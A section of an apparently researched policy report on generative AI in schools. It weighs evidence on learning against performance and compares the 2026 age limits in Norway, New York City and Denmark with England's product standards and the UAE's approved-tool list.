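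Tutor CoPilot suggested what an expert might say next to a particular pupil, and the tutor then had to say it, whereas the Turkish teachers mostly generated materials and accepted them with little revision. Sungu and colleagues think the teachers were delegating parts of their teaching, much as a pupil delegates an essay, but the trial does not prove that this caused the decline. The trial does weaken the case for giving every teacher a chatbot without saying what it is for, especially if the aim is to help the weakest teachers.

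The distinction between performance and learning also applies to feedback. Lu and colleagues found that university teaching assistants who had AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Their students produced better revisions, but did not do significantly better on a later test.

### Why averages across studies disagree

The meta-analysis *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (Gu and Yan, 2025) combined the results of 19 studies into one average effect, a Hedges' g of 0.683. Hedges' g measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. If this were a true learning gain, it would be several times the usual effect of a school programme.

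There are good reasons to doubt that performance gains with generative AI reflect learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure learning but reported academic performance. If some of the studies let students use the chatbot during the final task, the average partly measures the quality of the chatbot.

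Study design also inflates the averages. In the studies that *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* combined, the average effect was 1.216 in small samples and 0.547 in large ones. It was 0.984 on tests that researchers wrote and 0.557 on standardised tests. A test written for an experiment tends to match what the experiment taught, and small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

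More recent averages are lower. *LLAMA LIMA* is a "living" meta-analysis on mathematics, which Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold update as new studies appear. Its third version (2026) covers 24 studies and estimates an effect of 0.40, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.67. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies and finds an effect of 0.14, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or some harm.

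On 22 April 2026, a journal retracted a widely cited paper on ChatGPT's effect on student performance, Government Technology reported. The paper, published in May 2025, had combined 51 studies and claimed a "large positive" effect, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The paper concluded that governments could promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools. The editor cited discrepancies in the analysis and no longer had confidence in its conclusions, according to the *Retraction Note*.

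None of these averages supports a particular policy, because they combine results for products as different as hint-based tutors, plain chatbots and essay-feedback tools. A minister considering one product would learn more from a single trial of a similar product with similar pupils.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Most trials last hours or weeks, too short to show how years of AI use affect pupils. The longest set of evidence covers 30 months, ending in June 2025, and comes from the records of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. Strömberg and colleagues compared pupils who began using generative AI with those who never did, before and after the month each user started.

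Six months after pupils started using generative AI, their homework scores were about 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to about 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Among pupils who had started at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on high school entrance exams and 18% lower on college entrance exams.

About 81% of users finished homework much faster than even the quickest non-users while scoring well on it, which suggests they were copying answers. The rest spent as long on homework as non-users and had similar exam results. This matches the pattern in the smaller experiments, but here it appears with ordinary consumer products and across nine school subjects.

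The size of the effect is a reason for caution, though. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, enough to take an average pupil down to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging several subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect is about half as large by the usual single-subject measure. Even that would take the average pupil down to about the 24th percentile, and hardly anything schools try, good or bad, has an effect that large.

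The pupils also chose whether and when to start using AI. Someone who was losing interest in school might have stopped studying and downloaded a chatbot in the same month. The researchers reply that users and non-users had nearly identical scores until the users started, and that only five non-users had a comparable fall within six months. This is strong evidence against ordinary bad luck, but it also means that the average AI user suffered a decline that almost nobody else did, so another team needs to check the result elsewhere.

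Pupils reported when they had started using AI in a single survey in June 2025, and some had to remember back two years. The largest entrance-exam losses were also among the few who started early, when AI tools were weaker. The estimated loss averaged about 7% across all users who took the exams in June 2025.

Some evidence suggests that pupils or teachers are adapting. The loss after five months of use shrank from around 25% for those who started in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, although the models became more capable over that time. These changes make it hard to predict how trials with old models would turn out today, since better models explain more clearly but also produce better homework for pupils to copy.

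The World Bank's comment, *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, suggests that unguided use on this scale could outweigh the gains from controlled programmes such as the Bank's. The damage seems to come from work that pupils do alone, so the study supports action on homework more than classroom bans. The researchers propose giving more weight to in-person exams, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. They also found larger losses in lower than in upper secondary school, which lends some support to delaying use by younger teenagers.

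### The 20-point gap in PISA 2025

In September 2026 the OECD published results from PISA 2025, its test of more than 760,000 pupils aged 15 in 91 countries and economies. It was the first round since ChatGPT came out, and it asked pupils how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. Pupils who used AI for specific tasks scored on average around 20 points lower in science than those who did not, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. In *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026), who directs the OECD's work on education, describes 20 points as roughly a year of learning.

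The gap depends on what pupils used AI for and how often:

- **Drafting written assignments.** Pupils who never or almost never did this scored 509, while those who did it every day or almost every day scored 481, The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported. Those figures allow for family background.
- **Summarising texts and researching new topics.** Non-users again scored highest. Among users, those who did it between once a month and twice a week did better than those who did it rarely or daily.
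- **"To help me learn".** Weekly users scored about the same as non-users once the OECD allowed for family background. Daily and occasional users scored lower.

These are correlations, and the OECD warns against reading them as effects of AI. PISA tests each pupil once, so it cannot show whether a pupil's score fell after they started using a chatbot. Pupils who find writing hard have more reason to ask for a draft, and might have scored just as badly without one. It is also unclear why having a chatbot draft essays would lower science scores. The science gap could reflect wider habits of copying, but differences between the pupils seem at least as likely to explain it.

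The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* notes that non-users tend to come from poorer families, so family wealth does not explain their higher scores. Earlier attainment and study habits are harder to rule out. Pupils who did not use AI for these tasks were more likely than infrequent users to seek help when they needed it, which could itself improve their results.

According to The Star, daily AI users scored 13 points higher in science if their teachers regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information. This doesn't show that lessons in judging AI make its use safe, because better-off pupils get more of these lessons. Once the OECD allowed for the background of pupils and schools, assessing AI output had no association with science scores on average.

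Chatbots can't explain most of the long decline in PISA results, because scores in many countries were already falling before 2022. The 20-point gap alone doesn't justify any particular rule. It is consistent with the experiments on delegated work, but it would look much the same if AI did no harm and struggling pupils used it more. Giving the same pupils a second PISA test a year later would help show whether AI harms learning or struggling pupils are more likely to use it.

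### Younger pupils and longer periods

The biggest gap in the evidence is at the ages where governments have been strictest. Among the randomised trials in the Stanford review in which pupils used generative AI themselves, the youngest pupils whose grade is listed were in grade 6, at about age 11, while Norway's rule starts at age 6. The review includes no trial showing how using a chatbot, alone or with a teacher, affects an eight-year-old who is learning to read.

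The case for delay therefore depends on extrapolating from older pupils to younger ones. Young children have more basic skills still to learn and may be less able to notice when a tool is doing the work for them. These are sensible reasons for caution, and pupils lose little by waiting if schools can teach the same things without AI. But the gains in Sierra Leone came from teacher-controlled lessons in grades 7 and 8. A ban covering those grades would also rule out such lessons, so the same evidence can support an exception for supervised use.

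Long-term effects are almost as uncertain. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains last for long periods, and most of the follow-ups they describe took place days or weeks after the lesson. The Chinese study covers years but is not an experiment. Much of the newer research is also about science and programming at universities, and far less is about literacy. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes the evidence from ordinary school science on AI systems built for a particular curriculum as comparatively sparse.

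It is also unclear which pupils benefit most. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, those who were already doing well gained most, while in Taiwan the largest gains were among beginners and students at lower-ranked schools. A programme could therefore raise average results and still leave the weakest pupils further behind.

Governments could answer some of these questions as they carry out their policies. New York City, for example, could lift its one-year ban in randomly chosen schools first and, a year later, give all pupils the same test without AI. If it lifts the ban in every school at once, it will have no comparison group.

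## Age limits and the new bans of 2026

There is little research on children under 11, so the governments that restricted younger pupils' use of AI in 2026 based their decisions on evidence about older pupils, falling test scores or caution. Most chose age limits, but for different reasons, and which exceptions make sense depends on the reason.

### Consent, safety and basic skills

The oldest reason for age limits comes from data-protection law. Many online services need a user's consent to process personal information, and the law sets an age below which a child cannot give that consent alone. A parent can usually consent for the child, and a limit set for this reason then no longer applies.

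Governments also set age limits for safety, because a chatbot may produce violent or sexual material, give dangerous advice or encourage a lonely child to treat it as a friend. The seriousness of these risks depends on the product, and the safety case for a limit is much weaker if the supplier filters content well and a teacher is watching.

In 2026, the main reason for age limits and bans was to protect basic skills. Children who let software read, write and calculate for them may not learn to do these things themselves. Parental consent and content filters don't address this risk, because a chatbot that protects privacy and blocks harmful content can still write a child's story for them. Exceptions would make sense for pupils who already have these skills, or for tools that make pupils practise them.

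### Why 13?

UNESCO's 2023 advice to consider a minimum age of 13 for AI in classrooms matches the age used in privacy laws. American law requires online services to get a parent's permission before they collect personal data from children under 13, and 13 is also the lowest age at which European Union countries may let children consent to the use of their data. OpenAI used the same age in its terms. Legislators wrote these laws before ChatGPT existed, to protect children's data online. They did not base the age on research into when children can use a chatbot without harming their learning.

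It also fits schools badly. In Norway, for example, children can consent to online services from 13. But *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024), an advice page from the Norwegian Directorate for Education and Training (Udir), explains that a school cannot base its use of generative AI on consent from pupils or parents, which makes the age of 13 irrelevant. The tool must help pupils reach the curriculum's aims, and the school's owner, usually the municipality, must have assessed privacy and security. On that reasoning, a municipality could approve a chatbot for nine-year-olds, and turning 13 would not entitle a pupil to use an unapproved one at school.

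Udir still advised schools to shield the youngest pupils because of their age and maturity. It said municipalities can adapt AI to pupils' age by restricting who has access, or by giving the chatbot standing instructions to support learning at the right level before schools use it.

Other governments have also used age 13 as a cutoff. Japan's 2023 guidelines call for special caution with younger children, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*, and the United Arab Emirates has a rule for under-13s. China's education ministry issued guidelines in May 2025 that set limits by school stage. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, although teachers may use it in class. Lower secondary pupils may explore generated content in moderation and examine its logic, and upper secondary pupils may use the technology in inquiry projects.

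### Norway's decision of 19 June 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced the country's new line at his half-yearly press conference. The government asked Udir to issue national recommendations that met three requirements, which Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* lists:

- In grades 1 to 7 (ages 6 to 13), schools should generally not give pupils access to AI.
- In grades 8 to 10 (ages 13 to 16), pupils can use it gradually and cautiously, but only after their teachers have learned enough about it.
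- In upper secondary school (ages 16 to 19), pupils should learn to use AI appropriately, to prepare for further study and work.

Støre argued that uncritical use of generative AI makes pupils more likely to skip important steps in learning, and that Norwegian pupils' results were already falling. One in four pupils reads below the level the OECD considers the minimum for further education and work. Scores in many countries were falling before ChatGPT existed, so these results are poor evidence that AI caused the decline, but they do explain why a government would want to protect time for reading and arithmetic.

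The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, gave a more specific reason, that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation needed to use AI well (Elster and Sørbø, 2026, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*, NRK). Nordtun also wanted to avoid repeating what the government sees as the earlier mistake of introducing digital devices to young children uncritically.

Pupils who need AI-based tools will keep them despite the age limit, and the government asked Udir to look at uses that may promote learning, such as language teaching and individually adapted lessons. Younger pupils should still learn about AI without using it themselves.

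The decision drew opposing criticisms. The head of Utdanningsforbundet, a teachers' union, welcomed clearer national guidelines but called it "very intrusive" to remove access for every primary pupil. Ola Svenneby of the Conservative Party called the announcement surprisingly passive, because parliament had unanimously asked for age-adapted guidelines a month earlier.

### Law or advice

Legally, this is advice. The government asked for recommendations, and Støre also called them that when he announced them. International news reports described it as a ban or, like Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), a "near ban".

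Norway used stronger measures for related matters that same summer. At the same press conference, Støre proposed a statute to guarantee pupils in primary and lower secondary schools access to printed teaching materials. From 1 August 2026, the curriculum requires teachers in grades 1 to 4 to be especially cautious with digital devices and not to let them dominate teaching, according to Udir's *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn*. A six-year-old's use of a chatbot is covered only by a recommendation, unless the curriculum's binding rule on devices also applies.

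Some members of parliament had wanted more binding rules. The education committee's report of 12 May, Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)* (2026), records that the Socialist Left and Red parties backed a call from Norsk Lektorlag, another teachers' union, for concrete requirements on local authorities and "not just advice". The union also wanted money and training to accompany them. Members from three parties, including the Socialist Left, complained that schools had too few binding rules but also wanted teachers to keep their freedom to choose their methods. In a letter to the committee, Nordtun wrote that the ministry was continually considering stronger state measures because municipalities found the problem hard to handle alone.

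A municipality can turn the recommendation into a binding rule for its own schools, since pupils may use AI only within the limits that the school's owner sets. Stortinget heard that, before the decision, some municipalities prohibited AI altogether, others tried to make it easy to use, and many left the matter to individual teachers. National advice will probably narrow these differences, because a municipality that gives eight-year-olds a chatbot now has to explain why. But parents cannot enforce the advice if their municipality ignores it.

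The government has continued to make requests. Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) reported that in August Nordtun asked municipalities and schools to prohibit AI glasses in their rules of conduct. The main concern was safety, as pupils might secretly film each other.

### What Norwegian schools were doing before

Many primary schools would have to change their practices to follow the advice. In a 2025 national survey, 65% of primary school leaders and 89% of lower secondary leaders said their pupils used AI. Only a quarter of schools at these levels had a plan for it.

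Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026) interviewed 27 principals for Udir and published the results in *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* in the month of the decision. Few of the schools had a formal age limit, but in many, teachers controlled use in the lower grades and pupils gained more independence later. A national limit therefore formalises a distinction that many teachers already made by judgement, but it also replaces teacher-controlled use in the lower grades with almost no use.

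The principals were mostly optimistic, which slightly surprised the researchers. They valued AI for adapting lessons to individual pupils, translating material for pupils still learning Norwegian, and helping those with dyslexia or ADHD. They also worried about shortcuts, weaker critical thinking and pupils too immature to judge a chatbot's answers.

Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the principals had not measured whether pupils learned more. The report is most useful on compliance. Pupils often started using AI before their teachers did. Schools that at first reported not using AI in lessons turned out to use it to some extent, and some principals did not know which tools their staff and pupils had chosen. A recommendation may have little effect in such a school until the principal finds out what needs to stop.

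### New York City's moratorium

New York City had moved towards regulated use before it changed direction. Its March 2026 guidance set no limits by grade, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*. Parents had been campaigning for a moratorium since 2025. One of them, Kelly Clancy, had become alarmed when a fourth-grade son described AI-powered reading assessments replacing physical books, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. More than half of the City Council signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. The education department delayed its next guidance in June and told principals in July to stop buying software. In *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) credits the parents' organising with forcing the decision.

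On 2 September, eight days before the start of the school year, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from preschool through eighth grade. It covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and tutoring programs that respond to prompts, including those designed to withhold answers. The moratorium applies to about two-thirds of the city's pupils. High school students may make limited use of AI, for purposes such as AI literacy and career readiness, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026).

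Teachers have different rules. They may use approved tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. They may not use them to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel pupils in crisis or write special education plans, all of which involve a judgement about a particular child.

The city announced screen limits at the same time. Pupils through second grade will mostly not have their own devices in class. Taitt reports daily limits of 30 minutes for grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for middle school. Disabled pupils and those learning English can still use assistive technology.

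Officials told Chalkbeat that they were enforcing the moratorium by disabling AI features in 38 software programs that schools already used. They did not name the programs, which made it hard for teachers or parents to check a particular product. Disabling features is more precise than blocking a website, since a school can keep a reading program and lose only its chatbot. However, it depends on suppliers offering a switch and on the city noticing when an update adds a new AI feature.

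The city posted written guidance the same evening, but Chalkbeat found it was still unclear how much AI a product may contain, what happens to programs that break the rule, and who enforces it. City officials also admitted that they had little data on how much AI schools were using. That will make the moratorium difficult to review after a year, because nobody will know how much it reduced AI use.

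New York's measure is temporary and Norway's has no announced end date, but New York's is stricter while it lasts. The city runs its schools and can instruct them, and it bars many 13-year-olds whom Norway would allow to start using AI cautiously. *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026) describes the moratorium as part of a growing national movement to limit AI and screen time in schools.

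### Denmark and England in November 2026

Denmark took a similar approach to Norway on 25 November. New national guidelines advise that teaching in primary and lower secondary school normally take place without generative AI, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026). Pupils should learn about the technology from grade 4 but start using it in grade 7 at the earliest, and then only when it promotes learning in the subject. The newspaper says this is not a general ban.

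This tightens the 2025 recommendations, which left the decision about age to schools. The education minister, Magnus Heunicke, argued that children must learn to read, write, do arithmetic, concentrate and solve problems without help from chatbots.

England's position is less clear. On 17 November, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported the minister Paul Waugh's response to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots". The exchange concerned potential harm, so it was closer to a safety argument than to the Nordic argument about basic skills. A minister's answer does not by itself change what schools may do. The Department for Education's 2023 position covered conditions such as data protection and safeguarding, and did not prohibit chatbots. To turn Waugh's statement into policy, the department would have to specify whether "chatbots"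 includes tutoring tools built for schools, and whether the advice applies to 17-year-olds as well as seven-year-olds.

| | Younger pupils | Young teenagers | Older teenagers | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, May 2025 | No open-ended use alone; teachers may use it in class | Moderate exploration | Inquiry projects | Ministry guidelines |
| Norway, June 2026 | Generally no access through grade 7 | Gradual, cautious use in grades 8–10 | Learn appropriate use | Recommendations |
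| New York City, September 2026 | No student-facing tools | None through grade 8 | Limited use in high school | One-year instruction to the city's schools |
| Denmark, November 2026 | No use before grade 7; lessons about AI from grade 4 | Use in grades 7–9 if it helps the subject | – | National guidelines |

Each limit falls at an existing boundary between school stages, which is convenient because teachers and timetables often change there too. This also suggests that governments chose limits they could administer, since no study has found that the risk drops between seventh and eighth grade or between eighth and ninth.

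### The basic-skills argument

The governments' main argument has three premises:

1. Young children lose more than older pupils when they hand their effort to a chatbot.
2. Use at school adds to what children already do at home.
3. Later teaching can make up for whatever pupils miss by waiting.

If all three are true, keeping generative AI out of primary schools prevents real harm at little cost. They have very different support.

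Young children plausibly lose more than older pupils when they use generative AI. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot to summarise an article has probably already learned to read, but an eight-year-old who does so misses practice in reading. Younger pupils also know less, which makes it harder for them to notice a wrong answer. The study of a Chinese county found larger losses in lower than in upper secondary school, but its youngest pupils were in grade 7, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues down to age six.

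The experiments also suggest that harm depends on how pupils use the software. The European Commission associates lower learning with mechanical use, in which students take a chatbot's output at face value without adding their own understanding. Nordtun's point about self-regulation is that young children are likely to use chatbots this way if left alone. This is a good reason to prohibit unsupervised use, but a weaker reason to prohibit lessons in which pupils do the thinking, such as one where a teacher puts a chatbot's story on the board and the class looks for its mistakes.

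Age is also only a rough measure of reading skill. If pupils must learn to read before they use AI, some ten-year-olds are ready, while the quarter of Norwegian pupils who read below the OECD's minimum are still not ready in lower secondary school. A limit based on each pupil's reading would fit this argument better, but an age limit is much easier to apply, because teachers don't have to test every child and tell some that they can't use a tool their classmates can.

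The premise that school use adds to home use holds only for some tools. If a school buys a reading program with an AI tutor, pupils use AI that they would not have used at home, so removing the feature reduces their total use. Parents in New York objected to this kind of product, and disabling features in 38 programs addresses their objection directly.

It holds less well for homework with a free chatbot. Jyllands-Posten reported that 44% of pupils in a Danish survey of grades 6 and 8 used AI for schoolwork, in lessons or at home. Of these, 23% used it to get an answer without solving the task themselves, or about one in ten of all pupils surveyed. Those pupils can keep doing this at home whatever happens in lessons. Supervised lessons might reduce this kind of copying if teachers used them to show why it is a bad way to learn, or increase it by making chatbots seem a normal part of schoolwork.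 I doubt both effects are small, but no survey described so far separates them.

Later teaching can probably make up for a delay in learning to operate a chatbot. The products need little training and change every few months, so a ten-year-old who masters one in 2026 gains little that will still be useful at 16. Learning to read late is much more damaging, because a pupil needs reading in every other subject. If a government has to risk one kind of delay, it should risk the delay in using chatbots. This is the strongest argument for an age limit, and it does not require proof that AI harms young children.

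The premise is weaker for pupils who could learn reading or arithmetic better with a good AI tutor, because they would lose progress in the skills the rule is meant to protect. No trial has shown such gains in the early grades, but a ban in those grades also makes it harder to test for them.

Delaying AI use also works only if schools later teach pupils about it. Norway allows pupils in grades 8 to 10 to use AI only with trained teachers, and Marti and colleagues found that few schools taught pupils about AI systematically. If teacher training is slow, some pupils will have to wait until upper secondary school to use AI. Denmark reduces this problem by starting lessons about AI in grade 4, before pupils use it.

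The argument supports keeping children under about 11 from using general-purpose chatbots alone. It gives much less support to a ban on every student-facing tool up to age 14, which also rules out supervised lessons like those in Sierra Leone.

### Access, inequality and use at home

Disabled pupils and those learning the language of instruction have the clearest case for an exception. Norway and New York provide one, and a majority of the Norwegian committee accepted that AI can support pupils with learning difficulties. But a child who has undiagnosed dyslexia, or who arrived in the country last month, may have no tool until an adult recognises the need and completes the paperwork. Pupils may also avoid a program that marks them out from their classmates. Norway's recommendations would work better if teachers could grant the exception quickly, without waiting for a formal diagnosis.

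Removing AI from schools could also widen the gap between pupils from different homes, because well-educated parents can still help their children use a chatbot as a tutor. But the Norwegian principals feared that using AI in school would widen differences too, because strong pupils learn to use it well sooner than struggling ones. The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone give that fear some support, since pupils who were already doing well gained most. Neither a ban nor open access is therefore obviously fair. A school that wanted to narrow the gap would probably do best to give extra help from a teacher to the pupils who have least help at home, with or without AI.

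The most common objection to these bans is that children will use chatbots anyway, so schools should teach them to do it properly. This is a strong reason to teach children about AI, but a weaker reason to let them use it in class. Schools teach children about alcohol without supplying it, and about traffic without letting six-year-olds practise in it alone. The Nordic governments want to do something similar by teaching younger pupils about AI before they use it. It is unknown whether this changes what an 11-year-old does with a phone in the evening, and parents have far more influence over that than a ministry does.

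### What has changed since 2023

The network blocks of 2023 applied to pupils of every age, and often to teachers, but mostly covered only ChatGPT. The 2026 restrictions let teachers and older pupils keep using AI, but they cover more tools. New York, for example, now restricts a whole class of student-facing tools, including features inside ordinary school software.

Officials' arguments have also changed since 2023, when many feared cheating and could only suspect harm to learning. By 2026 they could cite experiments as evidence of that harm. Cheating is still part of the debate, and the Norwegian proposal that led to the request for age-adapted guidelines was meant to prevent it. But cheating is mostly a concern about honest grades, and the basic-skills argument would apply even to ungraded exercises, where pupils have no reason to cheat.

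New York's officials lifted the 2023 block after talking to teachers and technology companies, but they imposed the 2026 restrictions after a public campaign by parents and City Council members. That may make the new restrictions harder to reverse, even if trials show that a particular tool helps.

Governments have also made AI restrictions part of a wider effort to reduce screen use. Norway banned smartphones from schools in 2024, wants more printed books and plans to ban social media for children under 16. New York began its AI moratorium and its screen-time limits together. There are good practical reasons to combine these measures, but doing so will make their effects hard to separate. If reading scores in Norway rise by 2030, the cause could be books, phones, better teaching or less AI. To find out which, a government will have to compare schools that adopted the measures at different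 times.

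## Product standards and lists of approved tools

An age limit regulates what pupils do, such as by forbidding a 12-year-old to use a chatbot, and relies on an adult to notice when the rule is broken. A government can instead regulate the product, for example by requiring any chatbot sold to schools to refuse to write a 12-year-old's essay. New York City did some of both when it barred younger pupils from using generative AI and disabled AI features in its schools' software.

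Unlike rules about conduct, rules about products don't depend on pupils obeying them and adults enforcing them. But they mainly influence companies that want schools as customers, whereas conduct rules cover every product, including a free chatbot on a pupil's own phone. A pupil who finds the school's tutoring program too slow can open ChatGPT at home, so product rules can make lessons safer without doing much about homework.

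### Standards, lists and contract conditions

A product standard might require a tool to hide the solution to an equation until the pupil has tried to solve it, while an approved list names the tools that an education authority accepts. A contract condition, such as a ban on training the supplier's models on pupils' essays, gives the school a legal claim if the supplier breaks it.

A ministry could write a standard, test products against it, list the ones that pass and require suppliers by contract to keep meeting it. England and the United Arab Emirates have each done only part of this. England has a detailed standard but no list of products that meet it, so schools have to judge products for themselves. The Emirati ministry has listed 12 tools. Ata describes what each one is for but mentions no test that the tools had to pass.

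### What England expects of a product

The first version of England's product standards, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), called its requirements "expectations". The department had worked on them with companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to its *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. It then consulted experts again and held discussions with more than 1,000 pupils, according to the slides in its *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026. It calls the requirements "standards" and adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

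Despite the new name, the standards are still guidance. Some restate the law, especially on data protection, and the rest set out what the department "expects" of suppliers.

The network blocks of 2023 could stop access to a chatbot's site but could not filter the new text a chatbot produces each time, so the filter has to be part of the product. Under the filtering standard, the department expects this filter to work throughout a conversation, recognise harmful requests in other languages or with common misspellings, and adjust to a pupil's age and special needs. It should also work when pupils log in to a school account on their own phones, which extends the protection to homework only if they use that account.

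Products for pupils should record prompts and responses, and alert a supervisor when a pupil looks for harmful material or discloses something worrying. Before activating the product, the supplier must confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting children.

Suppliers must explain what data they collect, why they collect it and where they process it, in language that children understand. They should assess the privacy risks throughout the product's life. They must not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training models, without a lawful basis. Copyright separately protects pupils' own writing, so a supplier needs permission from a parent or guardian to train a model on a 14-year-old's essay. A teacher usually cannot give permission for a worksheet, because the school or other employer probably owns the copyright.

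The monitoring and privacy standards are hard to reconcile. The department wants products to detect signs of distress, including night-time spikes in use, sudden increases in requests for help, and mentions of suicide. A supplier can spot a change in behaviour only by keeping records of each pupil over time. The department tells suppliers to store the minimum necessary and restrict access to it, but detecting distress requires a lot of information about each child. Monitoring will also produce false alarms, for instance when pupils studying *Romeo and Juliet* mention suicide.

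### Withholding answers and discouraging attachment

The standard on cognitive development is meant to stop pupils relying on the software to think for them. By default, a product should start with a hint or ask the pupil to attempt a first step, rather than provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do the work. Signs of this include pasting text into an answer box or accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of the answer.

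Pupils had asked for something similar, a "schools mode", according to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026). The evidence for hints is mixed. They did better than a plain chatbot in the Turkish mathematics trial but worse than immediate answers in the American trial by Cao and colleagues. The department has still made one plausible teaching method into a general rule. It allows exceptions, such as reviewing what pupils already know, and says it may change the list as research develops.

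The standard applies least clearly to writing tasks such as essays. The department's list of covered uses, which it says is not exhaustive, includes personalised learning, digital assistants and interactive activities, but not "research and writing aids". The department also accepts that full solutions may be more readily available in a writing mode, as long as pupils cannot switch to it without some friction or a teacher's approval.

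To prevent emotional reliance, the department expects products not to imply that they have feelings or a personality. They should avoid statements such as "I think" and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-play exercises such as language practice. They should not invite pupils to discuss personal matters, and they should remind pupils that AI cannot replace human relationships. Each product should have a time limit that pupils cannot bypass. A separate standard, which also covers teachers' tools, rules out flattery, appeals to guilt, and advertising mixed with teaching.

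Most general-purpose chatbots would fail several of these tests unmodified, because they refer to themselves as "I" and answer questions directly. A supplier could fix much of this with standing instructions to the model. Reliable time limits, alerts and teacher reports take more work, because the supplier has to build them in software around the model.

### Who checks

England does not currently require an independent check of a product against its standards before a school uses it. The Department for Education tells suppliers to provide "sufficient evidence" that they comply. Its *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* notes that schools in England choose their own software. Regulators can enforce the laws behind some of the standards, but others have no law behind them, such as the one against a tutoring program saying "I think".

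Suppliers assess their own products against the standards. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the update. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* (Urquhart) makes a stronger claim for Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials. Both suppliers may be right, but a head teacher cannot easily check. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that existing certification and procurement schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent verification of how systems behave.

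What counts as compliance is not obvious. For example, a pupil could type nonsense to unlock a solution, and the supplier has to decide whether that was a "genuine attempt". According to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, the department is working with Oxford University on a collection of examples to show what the standards mean in practice.

On 10 November 2026 the government opened a consultation on a stricter system, a certification scheme that the department would run itself. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, writes that the proposal followed a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection authority, which found recurring gaps in compliance. Ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools as well as filtering software and pupil record systems, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech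 safety standards* (2026). A week after the consultation opened, a minister said that schools should not use AI chatbots, but the inclusion of tutoring tools in the proposals suggests that the minister did not mean to rule them out.

In England, the UK Safer Internet Centre already accredits school filtering systems by assessing suppliers against set standards, which is a small precedent for certifying AI tools. Powell explains in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that this accreditation "is not a guarantee" and covers filtering but not monitoring, so schools still have to test what they use. Certifying an AI tutor will be harder because the certifier has to judge long conversations that vary from one test to the next.

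### The Emirati guide and its 12 tools

The United Arab Emirates has taken a simpler approach. In November 2026, its education ministry issued a guide for parents that mostly concerns conduct. Pupils may use AI tools for brainstorming, revision and practice, but should not copy answers directly from them. They should also acknowledge the help and check the facts, Halawa reported in the newspaper Al Bayan. For schoolwork, they should use only tools that the school or ministry approves or recommends, because public applications may have age limits, privacy risks or unsuitable content.

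The ministry recommends generative AI tools only for pupils aged 13 and over. For other AI tools, it advises families to follow the developer's age limit and supervise where necessary. Its guide advises parents on the under-13 rule but gives them no way to enforce it. The guide also advises them to keep devices in shared family rooms and set a timetable for using them.

The privacy rules are short enough for a child to remember. Ata, in *Does your child use AI?*, lists seven kinds of information that pupils should never enter:

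- personal information
- login details for school systems
- identity card numbers
- photographs
- locations
- private family information
- sensitive school data

Parents should contact the school immediately about cyberbullying, hacking or misuse of data. In England the supplier must protect pupils' data, whereas in the Emirates much of this responsibility falls on children and their parents. A child who uploads a holiday photograph to make a poster breaks two or three of the seven rules, probably without realising it.

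The 12 tools on the ministry's list cover a wide range of uses:

| Use | Tools |
| --- | --- |
| Presentations, images and video | Canva, ImagineArt |
| Music and audio | Suno |
| Building applications | Lovable |
| Research and answering questions | Perplexity, NotebookLM |
| General assistants and language models | ChatGPT 5, Claude, Falcon, Gemini, Manus AI, Microsoft Copilot |

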